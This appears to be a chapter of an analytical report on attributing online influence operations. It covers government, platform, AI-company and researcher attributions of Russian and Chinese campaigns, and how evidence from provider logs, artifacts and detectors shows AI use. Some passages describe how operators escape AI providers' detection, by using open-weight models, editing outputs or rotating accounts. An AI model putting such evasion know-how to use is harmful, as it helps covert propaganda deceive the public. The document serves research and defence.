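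The standard of evidence for attribution matters most when a government wants to retaliate. The legal scholar Eichensehr, writing about cyberattacks, explains that a wronged state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible. International law doesn't settle whether lesser responses require attribution. Canada holds that governments have no duty to publish the basis for an accusation, and Kuehn (2023) notes that states have not agreed on a standard of evidence. After NATO blamed China for the Hafnium hacking campaign, a Chinese spokesperson said the technical details the United States had released were not "a complete chain of evidence".

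A confidence label won't satisfy a court by itself, because a judge would want to see the evidence behind it. Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not. A confidence level of 60 to 79 percent would pass that test if the number were sound, but Microsoft's "high confidence" can't be converted into a percentage. Smith and colleagues recommend that every major claim have independent indicators from at least two categories of evidence, a stated confidence range, and an explanation of the gaps. Analysts should also publish their methods so that others can repeat the work.

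In the corruption case, a lawyer for one of the channels would probably begin by asking for the Ukrainian intelligence lists. If Ukraine withheld them to protect its sources, the accusation could fail in court even if it were true.

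## How governments, platforms, AI companies and researchers attribute

Most public attributions come from governments, social media platforms, AI companies and independent researchers. A government's intelligence service may have intercepted the order to start a campaign. A platform can see which devices its users log in from, and an AI company can read its users' prompts. Independent researchers mostly work with what anyone can find online. None of them publishes everything it knows, and all have interests that could affect what they publish.

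| | Governments | Platforms | AI companies | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data they see | Intercepts, informants, records obtained by warrant | Logins, devices, advertising payments | Prompts, uploads, outputs, account details | Public posts, websites, leaks |
| When they name a state | When ministers or officials decide to | When internal data tie a network to a government; often they name only a country | Usually only a country, unless users reveal an employer | When traces match a known operation |
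| What they publish | Anything from a technical report to one sentence | Short summaries and sample posts | Case studies with selected details | Methods and examples, sometimes only for clients |
| Can outsiders check it? | Only the open-source part | The posts, but not the link to the operator | The posts, but not the prompts | Often, unless the accounts or data are withheld |
| Interests | Diplomacy, domestic politics, protecting sources | Regulation, relations with governments | Reputation, policy on AI | Funding, clients, publicity |

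### Paris, Berlin and Washington

France publishes more of its evidence than most governments. Its agency VIGINUM works from open sources, so readers can retrace much of its reasoning, and its 2025 report on Storm-1516 covers 77 operations. The agency looks for "foreign digital interference", which under French law must involve a foreign state or organisation, mass distribution by artificial means, plainly false or misleading claims, and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. Ministers decide separately whether to accuse a government, so the agency's analysts can leave a question open, as they did with whether Yury Khoroshenky belonged to GRU Unit 29155.

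Germany made a more precise claim than VIGINUM but published less evidence for it. On 12 December 2025 its Foreign Ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and accused Russia of using Storm-1516 to interfere in that February's federal election. A spokesman said that the intelligence services had traced the campaign to actors including the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank with GRU support. The ministry didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the link to the think tank on trust.

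In autumn 2024, American agencies issued joint statements that named particular election videos as Russian fakes but gave little evidence. Before the midterms of November 2026, the government's findings reached the public mostly through leaks and members of Congress. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a New York Times story of 18 September about classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised an online campaign to divide Americans. Officials told the newspaper that the campaign seemed less extensive and coordinated than some earlier efforts.

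Drozdiak's Bloomberg article *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) relied on unnamed people familiar with the intelligence. One of them said that Russia was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine, China was targeting races that mattered to US-China policy, and Iran wanted to undermine faith in the electoral system. The article opens by saying that all three countries are using AI to "turbocharge" disinformation before the midterms. It then says that officials feared the countries would use AI planning tools against the midterms, but that it wasn't clear they were doing so.

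On 21 October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, spoke to reporters about a classified briefing. They couldn't give details, according to *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Warner instead cited news reports about fake AI advertisements against two Democratic Senate candidates, James Talarico in Texas and Jon Ossoff in Georgia, as examples. His remarks don't establish that the intelligence agencies had confirmed those reports, though a listener could easily have concluded that they had.

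Even the main finding differed between articles. The Reuters story described Russia as "going after Democrats". In NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), the same two lawmakers describe a report that Russia opposes candidates of either party who have backed Ukraine. The two accounts are compatible if most of those candidates were Democrats, but nobody without a clearance can check. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, adds that both men hedged on how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been.

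Warner and Himes belong to the party they described as the target, so they had a reason to stress that part. The administration has interests too. President Trump has repeatedly rejected the intelligence agencies' findings about Russian help for his 2016 campaign, and in a televised address in summer 2026 he accused China of interfering in the 2020 election.

*Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that access for Congress had improved under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. But withholding assessments from the public makes a false claim harder to rebut. Warner and Himes told Matishak and other reporters that they had prepared for the president to dispute the results with an isolated, or even fabricated, piece of intelligence. Himes said he could at least go on television and say that he had received no such briefing.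 Viewers would then have had to choose between his word and the president's, with no published assessment to check either against.

The government has also cut the offices that shared such findings. According to Drozdiak, the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. Axios reports cuts to the offices at the State Department and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. CISA did not immediately answer when the Associated Press asked it in October 2026 about two suspected Russian videos.

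The free speech objection has some merit, because calling a claim Russian can also discredit Americans who sincerely believe it. But identifying who made a fake video doesn't stop anyone from repeating its message. Without those offices, a platform that finds suspicious accounts has fewer people to ask whether intelligence links those accounts to a foreign service.

### The celebrity deepfakes

In September 2026, videos on X appeared to show Julia Roberts, Sarah Jessica Parker, Christopher Lloyd and other actors urging Americans not to vote for Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of these videos, which were posted in pairs on 11 and 12 September and all carried CNN's logo. The actors seemed to accuse Democrats of corruption, of using children "for their own purposes" and of supporting "the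 Zelensky regime", and every clip ended with a request to share it. Lautman (2026) writes in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* that the makers took real footage, manipulated the sound and added the logo.

Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous group that tracks pro-Russian bots, spotted the videos. It attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian network that imitates Western news outlets and that other researchers call Operation Overload. The group had already investigated the network with the news agency Agence France-Presse, and they published their findings in January 2024, according to Recorded Future (2024).

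The Insider said it had obtained links to the original posts, which confirmed that the accounts belonged to Matryoshka. It withheld the links to avoid spreading the videos, which is a reasonable concern, but readers could not test the attribution without them. A list of account names and posting times, with archived copies, would have let other analysts check whether the same accounts had spread earlier Matryoshka fakes.

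The clips' shared logo, hashtag and script make it very likely that one group produced them all. They also fit Matryoshka's practice of using the logos of well-known media. But descriptions of that practice had been public for more than two years, so an imitator could have copied it.

Greenfield (2026) disputed the attribution in *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate*, a column in the conservative FrontPage Magazine, arguing that the videos could just as easily have come from a teenager with a powerful gaming PC. This is a fair point about the videos, since voice cloning is widely available. However, the attribution depends on the accounts that posted them, and a teenager wouldn't normally control accounts with a history of spreading Matryoshka's material. The Insider could have answered the objection by publishing that history.

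Greenfield also pointed out that the group is anonymous. Its members may have good reasons to hide from the Russian authorities, but outsiders can't examine their qualifications or funding. The group is named after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, so it isn't a neutral party either.

Other researchers offered some support. *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (Shalev, 2026) credits Darren Linvill of Clemson University with analysing the campaign. It also reports that fake clips soon showed Brandy Zadrozny, the MS NOW reporter who had exposed the campaign, retracting her story. In the same weeks, Graphika attributed a series of videos about Democratic Senate candidates to Matryoshka. Some of the videos imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. The series may include some of the celebrity clips, but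 NV's summary doesn't mention any actors.

By late October the attribution seemed much more authoritative. The headline of Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) ends with the words "U.S. intelligence says Russia is behind it." The article itself credits the finding about the celebrities to an anonymous bot-tracking project and links to the Russian version of The Insider's story. It cites the classified report only for the general finding that Moscow was using AI tools to spread disinformation. A reader who saw only the headline would have thought that a government had confirmed the project's finding.

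The midterm coverage thus combined several attributions with quite different support:

| Claim | Source | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka posted the 16 celebrity videos | Antibot4Navalny | Descriptions of the clips; account links withheld |
| Matryoshka posted fake news reports about Senate candidates | Graphika | Descriptions of the clips and of the operation's habits |
| Storm-1516 made videos about two Senate candidates | Clemson; Graphika and Alethea for one of them | The sharing accounts' past activity |
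| The Kremlin authorised a campaign | US intelligence, through the press | None |

The Storm-1516 attribution is the easiest of these to assess. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a fake newscast about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. The newscast used the name and picture of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Linvill tied this video and one about Talarico to Storm-1516 because accounts that shared them had also shared the operation's earlier material. That is good evidence that the videos and the earlier material had the same distribution network, but weaker evidence that they had the same producer, because Storm-1516 uses paid influencers, who can have other clients. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist, separately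 judged that both videos probably involved AI, but that is not evidence of who made them.

### What platforms know and keep

X took down the original posts of the Brown and Talarico videos and suspended the users for breaking its rules, which it could do without attributing the videos to anyone.

Meta more often names those responsible, as it did with Doppelganger. In September 2022 it announced the removal of a network that originated in Russia, and by December it was naming two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. The FBI's affidavit and the leaked files later supported what Meta had concluded from internal evidence about the Social Design Agency, although the FBI had Meta's records too, so its agreement isn't fully independent. When Meta can't identify the operators, it names only the country. Its threat report for the first quarter of 2025 describes removed networks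 from China, Iran and Romania, with sample posts and the number of accounts, but readers can't see the login or device data that link a network to its operators.

Microsoft said in its 2023 attribution model that most of its attributions would use only open-source data, and that it would add its own telemetry, the technical data its products collect, in limited circumstances. Outsiders could in principle repeat most of that work.

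Platforms also decide what data others can study. Twitter used to release full archives of the accounts it attributed to states, which is why much academic work on coordination uses those archives. It ended free access to its data feed in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, but most newsrooms can't use it.

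Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed vetted researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has no equivalent law, so a group investigating an American election may depend on a platform sharing data voluntarily.

Platforms have commercial reasons to be cautious about attribution. A company that accuses a government can lose access to a market, and one that discloses a large covert network on its service invites regulators to ask why nobody caught it earlier. But platforms also benefit from announcing takedowns, which suggest that they police themselves well.

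### OpenAI as investigator and target

An AI company can see an operation while people are still preparing it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company traced to China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China.

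The cluster it called "Data Center Bandwagon" produced the comments about household electricity bills. The users also asked for comic strips, based on a regional newspaper's genuine reporting, about the prices a power grid operator paid in its capacity auctions. Accounts on X posted the results next to links to real news. The users' other targets included Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. One document they uploaded described how to set up accounts that would escape detection, and another recommended lifelike personas and backup accounts for Facebook.

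OpenAI concluded that these users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. If so, it had identified the type of operator and sponsor, which outside researchers can rarely do from posts alone. But OpenAI doesn't name the company or the provinces, or explain which evidence supports its conclusion.

OpenAI was more cautious about the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", which produced cartoons and comments about American trade policy. The users asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying and petitioners, in terms that China's police use. One called the social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese name for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI thought it likely that the users supported activities aligned with the Communist Party's interests, but couldn't establish which institution they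 belonged to. Its caution is sensible because a contractor who writes reports for the police would use the same vocabulary as a police officer.

OpenAI also considered whether the network was linked to "Nine-emdash Line", an operation it had exposed in October 2025. One X account in the new network had posted images of the Philippine president that the earlier operation's accounts had shared. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection, which is right because anyone can repost an image. But it then wrote that the overlap "reinforces the impression of a nexus", which encourages readers to believe in the link anyway.

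The least well-supported attribution concerns OpenAI itself. From late 2025, a group of X accounts claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of them seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had no prompts to examine and had to rely on public posts, as an outside researcher would. It linked the group to "Tech and Tariffs" because the group's accounts had repeatedly amplified that cluster's X accounts, and accounts from both had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were also new and had few followers. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but much weaker than a log that connects a prompt to a post.

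OpenAI called the data theft claims "entirely false". It is in the best position to know, but it is also the accused. To support the idea of a state campaign, it compared the posts to earlier Chinese operations against Western rare earth companies and noted that they coincided with new American tariffs and a Communist Party plan that prioritised AI. This evidence establishes that China had a motive, but not who ran the accounts.

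OpenAI also has a conflict of interest in publishing the report. It needs data centres, and it benefits if people associate complaints about their electricity use with Beijing. The report calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". This is policy advocacy, and readers have reason to wonder whether the company would have publicised an equally small operation that praised data centres. A local campaigner with no connection to China could now face suspicion because of a few posts that hardly anybody saw.

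There is still a good case for publishing. Only OpenAI could connect the posts on X to the ChatGPT accounts, and other investigators would not have had that lead if it had said nothing. It disclosed that its own models had produced the cartoons, which was unflattering. It also acknowledged that the public was already concerned about energy prices and said it had found no sign that the posts spread beyond the operation's own activity. OpenAI could have reduced the conflict by letting an outside reviewer examine the prompts and account data before publication, and by putting its views on AI policy in a separate document.

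According to Drozdiak, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disabled accounts that used Claude to create and distribute material for Russian state media, including invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. Google, both a platform and an AI developer, publishes a regular bulletin on the influence operations it removes. A typical entry gives the number of YouTube channels, the country and the subject in a sentence or two, but doesn't explain why Google blames that country.

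Each of these companies sees only its own customers. OpenAI said it couldn't determine why the Chinese operators had used American models when China's "cyber special operations" favoured local ones. A team that used only those local models would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

### Independent researchers

Researchers outside governments and technology companies have less data, but they can often show more of it. DFRLab's study of the Armenian websites, for instance, showed why it found a common origin and why it did not attribute them to Storm-1516. University groups such as Clemson's don't sell security products, but they need grants and the goodwill of their universities. In 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations, Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory, one of the best-known groups in the field.

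Commercial firms have steadier funding and different incentives. Graphika says it has briefed more than 60 government agencies and that NATO and the European Parliament use its platform. Customers like these are mostly interested in hostile states, so a firm might be tempted to attribute too many networks to those states.

Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels with videos of AI-generated commentators or deepfakes of public figures. One invented character appeared on 154 channels. The videos repeatedly criticized the West and praised China, though much of the commentary was factual and unbiased. An analyst who relied on who benefits could have blamed Beijing, but Sadek and Turner wrote that they couldn't identify the operators or confirm that the accounts were linked, and that some might just be making money from views. They thought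 the channels probably shared a system for generating content.

Graphika's public summary contains little raw data. The firm offers the full report, including "attribution indicators with confidence scores", to people who fill in a form and agree to receive its communications. This is easy to do, but some of Graphika's other evidence is harder to check because it comes from the firm's own maps of online communities.

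### When attributors disagree

Investigators agree that Storm-1516 is Russian, but they disagree about who runs it. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Linvill called it "IRA 2.0" and said it had the same people, network and ownership as the Internet Research Agency. According to the same story, documents from a European intelligence agency tie John Mark Dougan to the Russian military, but he denies working for the Russian government. Germany blames the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, Ukraine blames GRU Unit 29155, and the 2026 leak suggests a role for the Social Design Agency.

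These claims could all be partly true. Former troll farm employees might make the videos while a think tank manages the project and the GRU pays for it. Ownership is the hardest part to reconcile, because Prigozhin, the troll farm's founder, died in the month of Storm-1516's earliest known activity. Linvill's evidence could be right about the staff but out of date about the owner. To resolve this, each organization would need to say which role it means and publish evidence that the others could test.

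Published retractions are rare. In early 2019 Twitter announced that it had misidentified 228 accounts as Russian and now associated them with Venezuela. Outside researchers could tell which of their findings to correct because Twitter had released data on the individual accounts, not just a total.

Someone other than the original source usually has to correct a mistaken attribution. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts supporting Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK had gone quiet. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views in total. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a chart showing a collapse in activity around the AfD and called it telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim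 a day later.

Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claims. The most cited chart measured automated traffic from Yandex's network, most of which comes from the program that indexes web pages for its search engine. It didn't count social media accounts. On 11 October, 1,022 accounts in Graphika's AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 posts from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Sunday totals in those communities had recently changed by as much as 38 percent from one week to the next.

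These figures are strong evidence against the claim that the strikes silenced AfD supporters on X. They don't rule out that some of the accounts were Russian, since an operator in Russia can post without using Yandex's servers. Graphika also used public Reddit counts, which anyone can check, but the AfD figures come from its own community maps.

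## What counts as AI involvement and what can prove it

A campaign can be called "AI-enabled" whether its operator had a chatbot correct the French in one post or used software to write fake news in batches. The label doesn't specify what AI did, how much the operation depended on it, or how anyone knows it was used. Often there is good evidence of AI use in one post or picture and none for the rest of the campaign.

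### Seven uses of AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases that involved its Claude models. Together with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it covers seven fairly distinct uses:

1. Translation and editing. The people behind "Stop News", a Russian operation with fake news sites for Africa and Britain, had ChatGPT turn long Russian texts into video scripts and then translate the scripts into French.
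2. Writing posts. A user in Kenya ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments.
3. Making images and voices. An operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, animated AI-generated faces, gave them Persian voices and presented them as ordinary Iranians.
4. Building sites, personas and tools. Operators linked to an Istanbul technology company used Claude's programming tool to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts, for a campaign aimed at Malaysian voters.
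5. Planning and reporting. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts for a radio station, score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.
6. Automated posting. An operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that ordered 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second script could publish the finished videos on YouTube to a schedule set a month ahead.
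7. Running a campaign autonomously. The closest example is an AI agent that members of the Mojahedin-linked operation shared. It kept its instructions in long-term memory files and could go on producing content without a person directing each session. It also read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and chatted with his contacts in his name.

Even in the last case, a human committee approved material. None of Anthropic's nine cases involved a model choosing a campaign's aims and targets as well as its words.

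Some operations depend on AI much more than others. Without a language model, the Bangladeshi operator would have had to invent hundreds of stories himself or hire writers. The Kenyan user had already decided on the messages and mainly wanted more tweets that sounded natural. Automated posting may not involve AI at all, since a simple script can upload videos at set times. Outsiders will never see some uses of AI. Someone who listened to the Central African station every day would have no way of knowing that Claude had drafted the presenters' contracts.

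The label can also make ordinary work sound covert. One of the users Anthropic banned worked for a Russian state broadcaster and had Claude write screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines. That is open propaganda, and using a chatbot to write it doesn't make it covert. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive. It therefore looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single prompts.

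A claim is more useful if it names the task and the items, as in "ChatGPT translated this video script into French". A claim this specific can be disproved, and each part of it needs its own kind of evidence.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how well it supports the claim that AI produced a particular item. An AI artifact is a trace of generation left in published content, such as a stray prompt. A provenance mark is a watermark or signed record showing how a file was made. A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether a machine generated it.

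| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's log that exactly matches a public post | A particular customer's account produced or edited the text before it appeared | Other companies' models, models run locally, heavily edited text | Only the provider, unless it shows someone the log |
| An AI artifact | A tool made this item, unless somebody planted the trace | Items the operator cleaned up, and everything else on the site | Anyone, while the page or an archived copy exists |
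| A provenance mark | A tool made or altered the file, if the mark is genuine | Files that never had a mark or have lost it | Anyone with software that reads the mark |
| A detector score | The item resembles machine output | Edited or mixed content; the score is only an estimate, with an error rate | Anyone with the same detector and the same item |
| An analyst's impression | The item deserves a closer look | Good AI writing, and people who write like a chatbot | Nobody, beyond agreeing or disagreeing |

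The order has exceptions. An intact digital signature from an image generator is harder to fake than a file name, so it can be better evidence than an artifact. But marks are often missing. Sadek and Turner found AI labels on most of the YouTube videos in their study of invented commentators, but saw none on the same kind of content elsewhere. YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic synthetic people and voices, so many of these labels are probably statements by the uploader, not technical findings.

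### Matching a log to a post

Log matching usually starts with a customer's account, not with a suspicious post. The provider's own monitoring may flag the account, or someone may send a tip. Meta supplied the lead in the "No Bell" case, and OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan user. Investigators read the account's prompts and outputs, then search public sites for distinctive wording from them. When they find a match, they need to check that the model produced the text before anyone published it. They can then examine what else the publishing accounts have posted.

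People also paste existing text into chatbots, so it matters whether a text was in the chatbot before it was published. In the "Trolling Stone" case, OpenAI found an article defending the alleged cult leader against Rolling Stone's reporting. The article appeared on 27 October 2025, and a Russian-speaking user had edited it with ChatGPT the day before, so the operation had the text before publication. But the user had asked for edits, so a person could have written most of it.

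Longer matches are also less likely to be coincidence. As an illustration, if two people writing about the same subject chose the same next word half the time, a three-word reply would match by chance one time in eight, and a 30-word post about one time in a billion. Investigators have to discount slogans and quotations, which people copy whole, but a long match in original wording is very hard to explain as coincidence.

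Copying is a more serious alternative, since anyone can repost a public tweet. Finding several different texts from the same batch on different accounts helps to rule it out. In an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. A stranger might have copied one tweet, but six accounts are unlikely to have posted six texts from one private batch unless they had some connection to the user who generated them.

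The nature of that connection is less clear. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the comments got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts. The user may have run the accounts or supplied comments to whoever did. The accounts also seem to have posted text that OpenAI's models hadn't written. The match is excellent evidence of how those six tweets were written, but only moderate evidence of who controlled the accounts.

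Anthropic found a Sputnik Africa post on X that was identical to Claude's output, and some headlines at the Russian news agency RIA Novosti that differed slightly from ones Claude had produced. Headlines about the same event tend to resemble each other, so a similar headline is much weaker evidence of AI use than an identical post. Anthropic also couldn't determine how much of what the outlets published had passed through Claude.

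Readers can check only part of OpenAI's account of the "No Bell" articles. Many of them carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research archive or the university library's catalogue, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile. The Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that analysts at Code for Africa, an outside organisation, verified the campaign. Anyone can repeat the searches for Godsin and conclude that he is probably invented, but they have to trust OpenAI that ChatGPT wrote articles published under his name.

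### What the logs miss

Operators often use several companies' models. "Stop News" published videos of an AI-generated newsreader, but OpenAI couldn't tell which company's software had made her. For the most elaborate videos, the operators had ChatGPT write a separate prompt for every two sentences of script, apparently to paste into another company's video generator. The "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for image prompts meant for Google's Gemini. If the Bangladeshi operator made pictures, he must also have used another tool, because Claude doesn't generate images.

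Providers can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. After Anthropic exposed an operation in 2025, OpenAI recognised its operators as the people it had banned in 2024 under the name "A2Z". If Anthropic had published nothing, each company would have known only about its own case, and anyone adding up the two companies' cases could have counted the same operators twice.

Open-weight models are a larger gap because anyone can download and run them without leaving a log with the developer. In the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, OpenAI found five cartoons on one Pixiv account that used the campaign's hashtag. Four were listed as AI-generated but didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models, so a search of OpenAI's logs would have missed this AI use.

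Editing makes the search harder even when the text came from the provider. In "Trolling Stone", somebody removed the em dashes from an article that was otherwise almost identical to ChatGPT's version. An investigator could still find that article, but might not if the operator had paraphrased it or put it through a second translation tool. A French caption in a "Stop News" video mistakenly has "ces" instead of "ses". The two words sound alike, and ChatGPT's translation had the right one, so OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack. A viewer might have concluded from the error that a person wrote the script.

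Finally, some content is hard to find. Anthropic acknowledges that its view of an operation ends when the material is published. The Bangladeshi operator had intended his output for livestreams. Anthropic found videos that matched his stories but couldn't identify the channels that had published all of it. He had also rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and a provider that misses some of an operator's accounts won't be able to match all of the posts.

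### The logo prompts in Falsos Amigos

Artifacts are valuable because outsiders can find them without a provider's help. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes a network of 11 domains and 16 social media accounts that recycled articles from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. The source code of four of the sites contained references to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. On one site, the address of the logo file included the words "vibrant and sleek logo design for a news website". The generator probably put the prompt in the file's name, and nobody changed it before uploading the picture. CopyCop's operators made a similar mistake when they left prompts in published articles.

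The file name is strong evidence that DALL-E made the logo. Somebody could type such a name by hand, but it's hard to see why they would do so on four obscure websites. The prompts also suggest the intended audience, since those on two of the sites included the terms "youthful global design" and "children aged 8-16".

A generated logo is not evidence about the articles, because a site can have one and still use human writers. For the text, Graphika relied on style, citing emojis, flowery phrases such as "lighting up the path", and closing lines such as "For young global citizens and business innovators". The closing lines are the best of these clues, since they read like the remains of an instruction to write for a particular audience. Flowery writing is weak evidence on its own, because judging it is subjective and press offices produced plenty of it before chatbots existed.

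Graphika judged it "very likely" (80 to 95 percent on its scale) that AI had helped to produce most of the summaries and translations. In its key findings, it wrote that the network "almost certainly" (95 to 99 percent) used AI to translate and summarise. The two statements are compatible because it is easier to be sure that AI was used for some of the articles than for most of them. A reader who sees only the key findings could easily apply the higher figure to the whole site.

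The network also gave its versions of a CGTN article the same publication time as the original, to the minute. That suggests automation but not necessarily AI, since a simple program could have copied the time along with the story.

### Was the Burke Institute an AI operation?

AI's role varied across the parts of the International Burke Institute. OpenAI could match ChatGPT's output to posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The operators also used ChatGPT to reply to real Substack users, usually with a request to follow the institute's channel. One operator generated German posts for "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries.

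OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles linked to the institute's experts were copies. That figure doesn't cover the website's reports on individual countries, which used a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI said its models hadn't written those reports either.

The "Svetofor" phrase suggests that some of the site's text was machine-translated. Modern translation programs are AI, so under a broad definition AI had a part in the website too, probably through another company's product. There is no evidence of AI involvement under a narrow definition that covers only text a model composed. A press report could accurately describe the site either way, depending on the definition it used.

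Calling the whole campaign an AI operation would be misleading. The operators used ChatGPT for much of the promotion, but the institute's credibility came from copied scholarship and borrowed names. Without ChatGPT, they would have needed someone to write short posts in English and German, and the website could have looked much the same. OpenAI describes AI as a supporting tool in the campaign.

Others gave ChatGPT a bigger role. The summary of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* credits it with helping to "build" the institute, "complete with papers, an index, and real experts". OpenAI's findings don't support that for the papers or the index. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's role, and nobody else can check its logs. But anyone can confirm the copying by comparing the articles with the originals.

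An outsider could have established a lot without the logs. Searching for a few sentences from an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor would have shown that Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, wrote it, not the Nottingham professor named on the site. A piece on migration carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site also claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Writing to a few of the people listed would have been enough to raise suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

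According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*, the institute said that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and maintains an open-access library of important works. The library might explain why other people's articles were on the site, but not why they appeared under the wrong names.

Other public traces made the institute look more genuine. *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a paper posted on a political science preprint server that May, presents the "Burke Sovereignty Index" as a measure of national autonomy in seven dimensions. Nobody had peer-reviewed it yet, but a journalist could have taken the index for ordinary scholarship.

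A careful outsider could have shown that the institute was deceptive and that a Slavic speaker had probably drafted some of its text. Without the logs, they would have had no firm evidence that ChatGPT wrote the posts, that the operators worked in Russian, or that the same person produced posts for the institute and for "Lahme Ente". Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports that Meta also considers the institute part of a Russian operation. Meta's assessment is useful support because Meta has its own data on the accounts, though it may also have started from OpenAI's findings.

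An AI detector wouldn't have settled the matter either. Even a perfect one would have labelled the copied articles as human, if people wrote the originals, and the promotional posts as AI. An analyst who tested only the website might have concluded that the operation didn't use AI, and one who tested only the LinkedIn posts might have assumed a chatbot had written everything.

### What finding AI, or not finding it, leaves open

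Failing to find signs of AI use in a text is weak evidence that a person wrote it. Suppose an analyst thinks a person and a model are equally likely to have written an article, and that one in ten AI-written articles contains a visible artifact. Finding no artifact lowers the probability that a model wrote the article only from 50 to about 47 percent. A failed search by an AI provider is slightly stronger evidence. If the provider supplies 40 percent of the AI text that operators publish and would recognise all of it, finding no match lowers the probability from 50 to about 38 percent.

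A claim that a person wrote a text needs its own evidence, such as drafts, a writer's account or an earlier original. The 34 copied Burke articles have earlier originals, often with named authors. OpenAI ruled out only its own models for the country reports, so a person, another company's model or both could have written them.

Evidence that an operation used AI doesn't show who ran it. The Falsos Amigos logos came from an American product, but Graphika placed the operators in China based on evidence unrelated to AI. All the domains had Chinese registration records, four of the five Facebook pages had managers in China, and one site's certificate named a company that two Chinese state broadcasters had set up. Graphika still couldn't name a specific operator.

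Polished work isn't a sign of a state sponsor. Anthropic argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind a hacking operation, and its influence cases suggest the same. In one, a single person in Bangladesh ran a system that would once have needed a staff of writers.

A provider's records can sometimes identify an operator through what users reveal, rather than through the use of AI itself. Anthropic linked three operations to Iranian institutions partly because the users kept mentioning where they worked and had Claude produce documents with official footers. An outsider who sees only the finished post doesn't have this evidence.

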